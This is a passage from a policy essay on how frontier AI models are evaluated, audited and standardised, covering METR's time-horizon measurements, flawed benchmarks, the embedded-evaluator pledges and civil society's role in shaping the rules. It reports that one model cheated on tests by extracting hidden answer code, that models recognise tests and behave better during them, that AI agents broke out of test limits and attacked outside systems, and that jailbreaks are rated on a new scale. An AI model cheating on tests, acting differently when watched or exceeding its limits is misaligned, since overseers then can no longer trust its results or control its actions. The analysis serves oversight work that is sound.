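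METR can locate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some tasks. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *How to game the METR plot* argues that because METR assumes the shape of the curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend.

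METR has since addressed part of the problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, has a full title which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes more open-ended work, where the models did worse. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

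Most earlier tasks had answers that a computer could check, and developers can train models on such tasks much more easily than on work that needs judgement. A time horizon based on checkable tasks may therefore exaggerate how much of a researcher's job a model can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found large differences even within technical work. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. The average alone would not show a regulator which parts of AI research still needed people.

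### Getting a model to do its best

Outside testers often have little time to find out what a model can do. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. It tested the model on five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary.

Companies' own staff can spend far more on using models than safety testers do. In October 2026, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of usage used $23,000 worth of coding agents a day at list prices. A tester with a smaller budget could miss abilities that a company's staff use every day, or that a well-funded attacker would discover.

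Refusals can also hide an ability. If a model refuses to write an exploit, the tester learns something about its safeguards but not whether it could have written one. Testers therefore need a version that doesn't refuse, as well as the version the public will get.

### Benchmarks that mark right answers wrong

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI coding, shows that a popular benchmark can be flawed in more than one way. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model has fixed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also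 found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

A different study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI agents' fixes that had passed the tests. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% would produce acceptable fixes for only about 40% of the problems.

Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, while prior exposure and low standards make it look better. These errors may not cancel out, and their sizes will differ between models. A company comparing two of its own models may still learn something from the benchmark, but a law shouldn't depend on whether a model scores 79% or 81%.

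### One model and a 24-hour rule

METR had a harder scoring problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR (2026) uses "cheating" to mean exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

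METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated the horizon with them counted as successes and with them excluded, and the three results were very different.

Suppose a law required outside review before the release of any model with a 50% time horizon of 24 hours or more. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula and assumes that Sol's success falls with task length at the same rate as Opus 4.5's.

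| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does the 24-hour rule apply? | Implied success on 24-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | 39% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | 65% |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes | More than 80% |

The scoring convention decides whether the law applies, although the model is the same in every row. Each convention has a defect. Counting cheating attempts as successes exaggerates the model's ability, because copying a hidden answer doesn't show that it can do the work. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Under a rule like this one, counting them as failures means that a model that cheats more gets a lower score and is more likely to escape review, even though finding and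 exploiting a weakness in a test environment is itself a sign of hacking skill.

Fixing the convention in advance would prevent arguments after the result, but the result would still be uncertain. The intervals in the first two rows both include 24 hours. A cautious law could apply whenever the upper end of the interval exceeded the threshold, which would cover Sol even under METR's normal method. If a more lenient law used the lower end, it would not cover Sol even with the cheating attempts discarded. METR also believes that the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the law would have to specify the wording too. A sensible rule would treat a test with a very high rate of cheating as invalid and delay the release until someone had run a better one.

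METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the general trend in AI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. This seems reasonable, but METR relied partly on the developer's own figures, and a legislature can't easily turn such expert judgement into a fixed threshold.

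### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deceiving people, then put it in situations where it could secretly break them. The rate of such covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less common. An unknown part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

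METR found a similar effect with GPT-5. According to its report, as quoted by Ivanov, METR planted false labels in some tasks, stating the type of evaluation or the behaviour the testers wanted. GPT-5 was more likely to refuse a task if the label described a test of dangerous hacking skills, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final answers.

Newer models are better at recognizing tests. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability, according to METR. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could show its full skill on a coding test and behave better than usual on an alignment test. Redwood Research argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers'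 reports suggest, partly for this reason. It adds that combining many such tests gives little extra assurance if they share the same weakness.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had a comparable fault. Their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, and researchers helped to expose the scheme by measuring emissions on the road. Studying AI models in ordinary use could help in the same way. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test detection on purpose, so investigators could find it in the software. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no equivalent code to find. If a future model shows fewer faults, testers may struggle to tell whether it behaves better or is better at avoiding detection.

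### What novices did in a laboratory

Written biology tests are cheap to run, but they can't show whether someone would succeed in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that tried to find out. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet.

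Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

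The models of the time did well on written biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that such scores overstated their practical help to novices. It is much weaker evidence that AI gives no dangerous help, because very few people in either group finished and the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers would have needed roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%. The models were also out of date when the results appeared in February 2026, and the trial doesn't show what a novice could do with a model from the end of that year.

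### Measuring acceleration inside Anthropic

Evaluators can also avoid artificial tasks by measuring what happens inside a company that uses its own models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes how METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to see whether AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

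The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain. The index may exaggerate the change, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

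Staff opinions are even harder to interpret. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, and in May METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

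Counting code avoids some of the problems with opinions but creates others. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied at least a doubling of each researcher's output if the code was similar in quality and length. Some of his colleagues disagreed. A trial that randomly banned AI from some tasks would be more convincing, but METR (2026) found that developers avoided submitting tasks they would hate to do without AI. Leaving out those tasks probably makes AI look less useful than it is.

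Access to Anthropic let METR produce a higher estimate of how much the company's AI development had accelerated. Anthropic's public figure had been 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see. Anthropic said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

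The report also led to disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it already had, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's September evaluation of Opus 5.5 had considered whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but was not meant to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds. Better data alone would not settle the question, because one reader might consider a doubling in speed dramatic and another might not.

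### What money and access can fix

Long tasks are expensive but affordable. If METR paid three skilled people $100 an hour to attempt each of 50 new 40-hour tasks, their pay would total $600,000, about 6% of CAISI's yearly budget. More funding could also pay for a larger laboratory trial, manual checks of benchmark questions and more computing time for elicitation. Access to unreleased models and internal records would give independent auditors a better idea of what companies can already do.

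Testers may not have time to measure how long people take on the longest tasks. METR's original 2025 study found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but among recent models it has doubled about every four months. Once test tasks take a person four months, the horizon could double before anyone has finished one. Testers could instead estimate how long such tasks take, but errors in those estimates would carry over into the time horizon. They could also stop using human time as the measure. METR has developed an alternative based on cost, though The Decoder notes that it covers only AI working alone, while researchers normally work with AI.

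Other gaps need new science. Researchers don't know how to build an alignment test that an advanced model can't distinguish from real use, or how to prove that a model lacks an ability that testers have failed to draw out. They also can't reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe from test scores. Adding more tests with the same faults would not help much. A better understanding of the calculations inside a model might help, because testers would then depend less on how it behaves in tests.

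### Acting on imperfect tests

Governments often have to act before the evidence is complete, though a company could argue that tests this weak can't justify holding back a valuable product. In 2025, a group of experts advising California wrote that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary tools to implement policy", according to Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. If governments always waited for stronger evidence, developers would benefit from keeping it weak. The group also described how tobacco and energy companies had tried to undermine evidence of their products' risks.

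An inaccurate test can still be worth acting on. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new models have a dangerous ability, and a test flags 70 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 160 flagged models, 44% are dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in damage on average, the expected damage from releasing a flagged model is about $440 million. A delay that costs $200 million is therefore justified, even though most flagged models are safe.

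Of the 840 models that pass, 30 are dangerous, or about 3.6%. The expected damage from releasing a model that passes is only about $36 million, so the same delay would not be worthwhile. But if a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage rises to about $360 million, and passing the test is not enough to justify release without further precautions.

These calculations depend on knowing how often the test is wrong, and testers can't establish that when models recognise tests. A government could also use weak evidence, such as the disputed jailbreak behind the Fable 5 order, as an excuse to punish a company. A failed test is a good reason for a short delay and a second test by a different team, with published reasons where security allows. It is a much weaker reason for a permanent ban, because the harm from a false alarm would then keep growing.

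## Which standards are missing, and who is fit to audit against them?

Frontier AI still has no agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable, how to contain a model during training, which incidents to report, what a safety report must contain, or who is qualified to audit a developer. Work on containment and incident reporting sped up after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, but a common limit on risk remains the furthest away. Existing certificates cover a company's management or its finished products, and none shows that a frontier model is safe. Most people able to audit such a model work for public testing institutes or a few small non-profits, and developers largely decide how much these auditors see.

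### Common risk thresholds

Developers largely agree on which catastrophes to look for. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts them into the three usual groups: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous behaviour by autonomous systems. METR found that the developers' safety frameworks all use capability thresholds.

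A capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Suppose two developers both tighten their safeguards when a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. One then accepts a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, while the other accepts a 0.01% chance of the same attack. Both have followed their frameworks, but the first tolerates 100 times as much risk. A risk threshold would set the same limit for both. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

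No regulator has set a numerical limit on acceptable risk from frontier AI. The EU's Code of Practice has each signatory define its own risk levels and justify what it accepts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* only describes how companies currently look for dangerous abilities. A numerical limit may also be premature, because testers can't yet turn test scores into probabilities of catastrophe. A more realistic first standard would list test results that trigger the same safeguards at every company.

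### Security during training and internal use

Most safety practices were designed for a model's release, but the break-ins of 2026 happened earlier, while developers were training or testing their models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems, especially now that risks emerge during development. The institute set out the technical practices it considers most urgent and offered to develop them with companies. It hopes they will later inform formal standards, but does not want to make them compulsory.

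In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

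On 16 October three US agencies, including CAISI's parent body, published ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test powerful agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes several of them. The agencies advise developers to give an agent only the access its task needs, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and have a policy for shutting it down if the monitoring fails. They also say outside auditors should check the controls. An auditor could verify that the gateway exists and works. It would be much harder to check whether a developer followed the advice to start training only if senior leaders are "satisfied" with the risk, because the agencies let the leaders decide what satisfies them.

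In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that frontier training should have no live internet access at all, which is a stricter rule in one respect. It also reports that it has its strongest models try to break out of the system. If OpenAI can train competitive models this way, other developers will find it harder to argue that a common rule would be impractical. Outsiders would first need to confirm that OpenAI does what it describes.

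### Incident definitions and reporting deadlines

California and New York will soon have different deadlines for reporting the same incident, and California's definition may have excluded the attack on Hugging Face because nobody was hurt. The US agencies' October document has a wider definition. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration has told agencies to use in place of AI. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack because it doesn't require an injury. It also differs from that of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, because the AI system must be the source. If a hacker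 tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the definition excludes that case even if the damage is identical.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They ask developers to report incidents and near-misses voluntarily and to tell the public "as early as feasible". That wording sets no specific time limit, so it would be hard to show that a developer had told the public too late.

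The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that the three activities in its title need separate systems. Companies share information continuously and voluntarily, and will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority after a defined event, and incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage. The Forum wants reportable incidents defined precisely and near-misses left to voluntary channels. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the company has already found the cause.

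The warning about deadlines is fair, but a company could give a brief notice within days and explain the cause weeks later, much as the EU's Code already provides. The Forum's wish for a narrow definition deserves more suspicion. The Forum also wants the companies that must report to help write the definition, and they would benefit from one that left out embarrassing cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, but under a definition limited to deaths and injuries, the state might have learned of very few of these incidents.

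### What a safety report should contain

Developers' reports vary so much in length and detail that readers struggle to compare them. METR (2025) has published a model safety framework, based mainly on the EU's Code, for anyone to copy. The OECD is testing a second version of a questionnaire with the same questions for every company. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one company answered "yes" when asked whether it used incident reports to identify risks. Common questions make answers easier to compare, but an outsider still has to check whether the answers are true.

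Guidance on the tests behind these reports is further along. In July an international network of public institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first document on good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In May OpenAI published its advice in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it hoped would inform emerging standards. The company has run many such tests and knows where they go wrong, but it shouldn't be the main author of the rules for the people who evaluate it.

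A common standard could start with a few facts that change how a reader interprets a result, including the exact model version, how much the testers spent on drawing out the model's abilities, how they treated cheating, and what they could not check.

### Auditor qualifications

Unlike financial auditors, auditors of frontier AI have no exams to pass and no licence that can be revoked, although SAFA reportedly plans to certify them and California will keep a register of AI auditors. The British government and BCS, the professional body for information technology, launched a group in June to build trust in AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The government had earlier planned for such a group to work on a code of ethics and a list of the skills an AI auditor needs.

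An auditor of a frontier model also needs a secure laboratory. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two of its outside testing partners. A careless auditor could therefore cause the kind of incident that audits are meant to prevent, so certification should cover an auditor's computer systems as well as its staff.

Auditors also face more evidence than any team can read. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. A standard should therefore require auditors to state what people read, what AI read, and how often people checked the AI's conclusions.

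### What existing certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is the best-known basis for certifying a company's use of AI. An auditor checks the company's management system, including who is responsible for AI, how the company assesses risks, what records it keeps and how it corrects mistakes. The audit can expose disorganisation, but the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

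Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that the British Standards Institution (BSI) added on 14 October 2026. One prepares makers of high-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, for the EU's compulsory assessment, but BSI can't issue the official certificate until it becomes an approved body under the AI Act. Another tests finished applications built on language models, for example by checking whether a chatbot's answers are correct and free of abuse. The third examines how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product.

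Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a frontier model and obtains every applicable certificate. Its customers would have good evidence that the bank runs its AI in an orderly way and that the chatbot answers mortgage questions correctly, but no evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid or had tried to escape its controls during training. The bank couldn't find this out either, because it has no access to the developer's records.

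European standards will not fill the gap soon. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The EU has since postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to December 2027. The requested standards cover systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring and biometrics, so the voluntary Code remains the main detailed guide for developers of frontier models.

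### How the Jailbreak Rating Framework is taking shape

The Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks shows how an industry standard develops. Rating jailbreaks became urgent in June, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of its own scale. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled the draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software, and worked on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

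The Forum then published version 1.0 of a very similar scale and invited comments until 21 December 2026. It advises against relying on the scale in the meantime. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a rater gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood. The last column below shows the scores for an invented jailbreak.

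| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: capability gain | The attacker gains nothing that other tools don't offer | The model is about as capable as one without safeguards | 2 |
| Severity: capability scope | It works for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 1 |
| Likelihood: ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can use it with little effort | 3 |
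| Likelihood: ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money or special access | Anyone can look it up | 1 |

The example scores 3 out of 6 for severity and 4 out of 6 for likelihood, which add up to 7 out of 12. The framework turns these scores into a rating from low to critical, but it gives capability gain the most weight, which limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A jailbreak with no capability gain and the top score on everything else would total 9, but it wouldn't count as more serious than the example, because attackers could do the same damage without the jailbreak.

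A scale like this would have helped in June by requiring the government and Anthropic to say how much the Fable 5 jailbreak added to what other public models could do, which was the central disagreement. They might still have chosen different scores, but outsiders could have seen why.

The main weakness is that the comparison changes as other tools improve, so a jailbreak that scores 2 in 2026 may score 0 in 2028 although it does just as much harm. A careless developer could lower its competitors' ratings by releasing a powerful model with weak safeguards, because jailbreaks of their models would then add less. Raters should therefore record which tools they used for comparison. It also matters who maintains the scale. The Forum's members are all developers, whereas the international association of incident-response teams that maintains CVSS includes many organisations that have to deal with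 software flaws as well as companies that sell software.

### What makes an audit worth trusting

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor needs to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. With "white-box" access, the auditor can study the model's internal calculations and retrain a copy to stop it refusing requests, which may uncover abilities that refusals hide. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. These records could show, for example, that the developer had trained the model on the test questions.

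Good access to a model is less useful to the public if the developer controls what the auditor publishes. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this condition at the top of its post.

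Payment can also affect an auditor's judgement, as the trial with polluting factories in Gujarat showed. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Accenture may still do competent work, but it would risk a valuable partnership by publishing a damaging report.

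Public institutes don't need the developers' money, although they can depend on other governments. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them. In October a British minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to demand models.

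Researchers who work without a company's invitation are the most independent but also the least protected, because a company can suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow agreed rules. It also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to send each report to every affected company, since the same weakness often exists in several models.

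Employees who talk to auditors may need protection too. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Either way, remaining staff may now hesitate to volunteer information, and auditors often don't know what to ask for until an employee tells them.

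Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) try to combine these requirements in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose giving outside auditors secure access to confidential information so they can check a developer's safety claims and practices. Each audit would carry one of four "assurance levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These labels would stop a company from presenting a two-week test as a full inspection. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal, though not all contributors endorsed every claim.

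### What became of the embedded-evaluator pledges

When Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman specified "employee-like access". Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can tell the public if it thinks a redaction went too far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both developers had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

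According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks also get teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The six evaluators can't check everything, but they can investigate selected questions in depth.

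OpenAI followed on 16 November with four partners and narrower terms, which it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
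| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months, talking mainly to pre-approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models used only internally |
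| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would deter most people from reporting a problem their managers wanted to hide. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

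Apollo did secure one useful right, which is to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that their access is far more limited than an employee's. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important omission, because the Hugging Face attack raised questions about how the company made decisions as well as how its agents behaved.

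OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Standards are indeed lacking, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had a month earlier. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, which would bring an outside evaluator closer to judging whether OpenAI acts on its own tests.

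## Should civil society help design the watchdog?

Civil society should help design any AI watchdog, and it needs votes on the board if no government supervises the watchdog. The companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum promised in 2023 to consult civil society, but there is no known public record of a consultation on the Forum's design, and everyone on its board today comes from a member company. The EU later drafted its Code of Practice with about 1,000 participants in just over nine months. That process was much more open, though AI developers still had closer access to the drafters than anyone else.

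### What happened to the 2023 promise

In July 2023 the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum wrote that they would consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks on the design of the Forum". Anthropic's copy of the joint announcement and Google's *Frontier Model Forum* both have this wording. The version on the Forum's own website in May 2024 was almost identical, except that the companies planned to consult on the Forum's "work" rather than its "design".

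A consultation on the design could have covered whether companies should control the board, while a consultation on the work could take that control for granted and cover which risks the Forum should study first. The same passage also differs slightly in how it describes the Forum's future advisory board, which would be "representing" a diversity of backgrounds in the companies' version and "drawing from" one on the Forum's website. Both changes slightly weaken the promise, but they may be ordinary editing.

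It's unclear whom the companies consulted, what advice they received, or whether it changed anything. They may have held useful conversations in private. Ten months after the announcement, the website still said a consultation would take place "in the coming weeks", probably just because nobody had updated the page.

In October 2023, when the Frontier Model Forum appointed Chris Meserole as its first director, Reuters (2023) reported that the Forum would create an advisory board in the coming months. In September 2024 the Forum still wrote that a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society "will" inform its work. By September 2026 it had removed that sentence from its description of its governance, which now mentions only an operating board of member companies' representatives. No list of advisers is known to exist, so the advisory board may never have met, or it may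 have met without publicity.

The Frontier Model Forum does work with outsiders elsewhere. It was a founding member of a consortium on AI safety that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up in 2024, and it called such "multi-stakeholder processes" vital. But joining the consortium doesn't give the other members any say over the Forum.

### How Europe drafted its Code of Practice

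The European Commission's AI Office started work on the Code on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. They included AI developers, smaller businesses that build on their models, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The office had already received almost 430 written submissions. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups and wrote the text.

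The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and participants had two to four weeks to comment on each. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Participants could see what changed between drafts and complain about it publicly, which was impossible with the Forum's charter.

They could not vote, however, and some had much better access than others. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that developers had privileged access. The AI Office had invited developers to separate workshops with the experts writing the Code. Most other participants had to make their case in large online meetings, where they typed questions into an app and upvoted the ones they wanted answered.

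The Commission had defended the workshops when the process began, explaining that developers would have to follow the Code and promising to give the other participants minutes of the meetings. The developers' role in carrying out the Code is a good reason to hold some technical meetings with them, because rules don't protect people if engineers can't implement them. But participants who only read the minutes can't respond to a company's claim when the drafters hear it. The office could have let a few civil society experts attend the workshops, with an exception for trade secrets.

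We can't tell how much the extra access changed the Code. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers had to assess. In the third, the drafters moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider, and Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, left the process in protest at its direction. The drafters may have agreed with the companies on the merits, or they may have wanted to concentrate on catastrophic risks. In either case, civil society groups had no way to stop the change.

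### Who wrote the Dumfries House Principles

The most recent attempt to write common rules with outsiders began on 17 September 2026, when King Charles hosted AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published ten principles. Among other things, they state that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that people must stay accountable for the most serious decisions.

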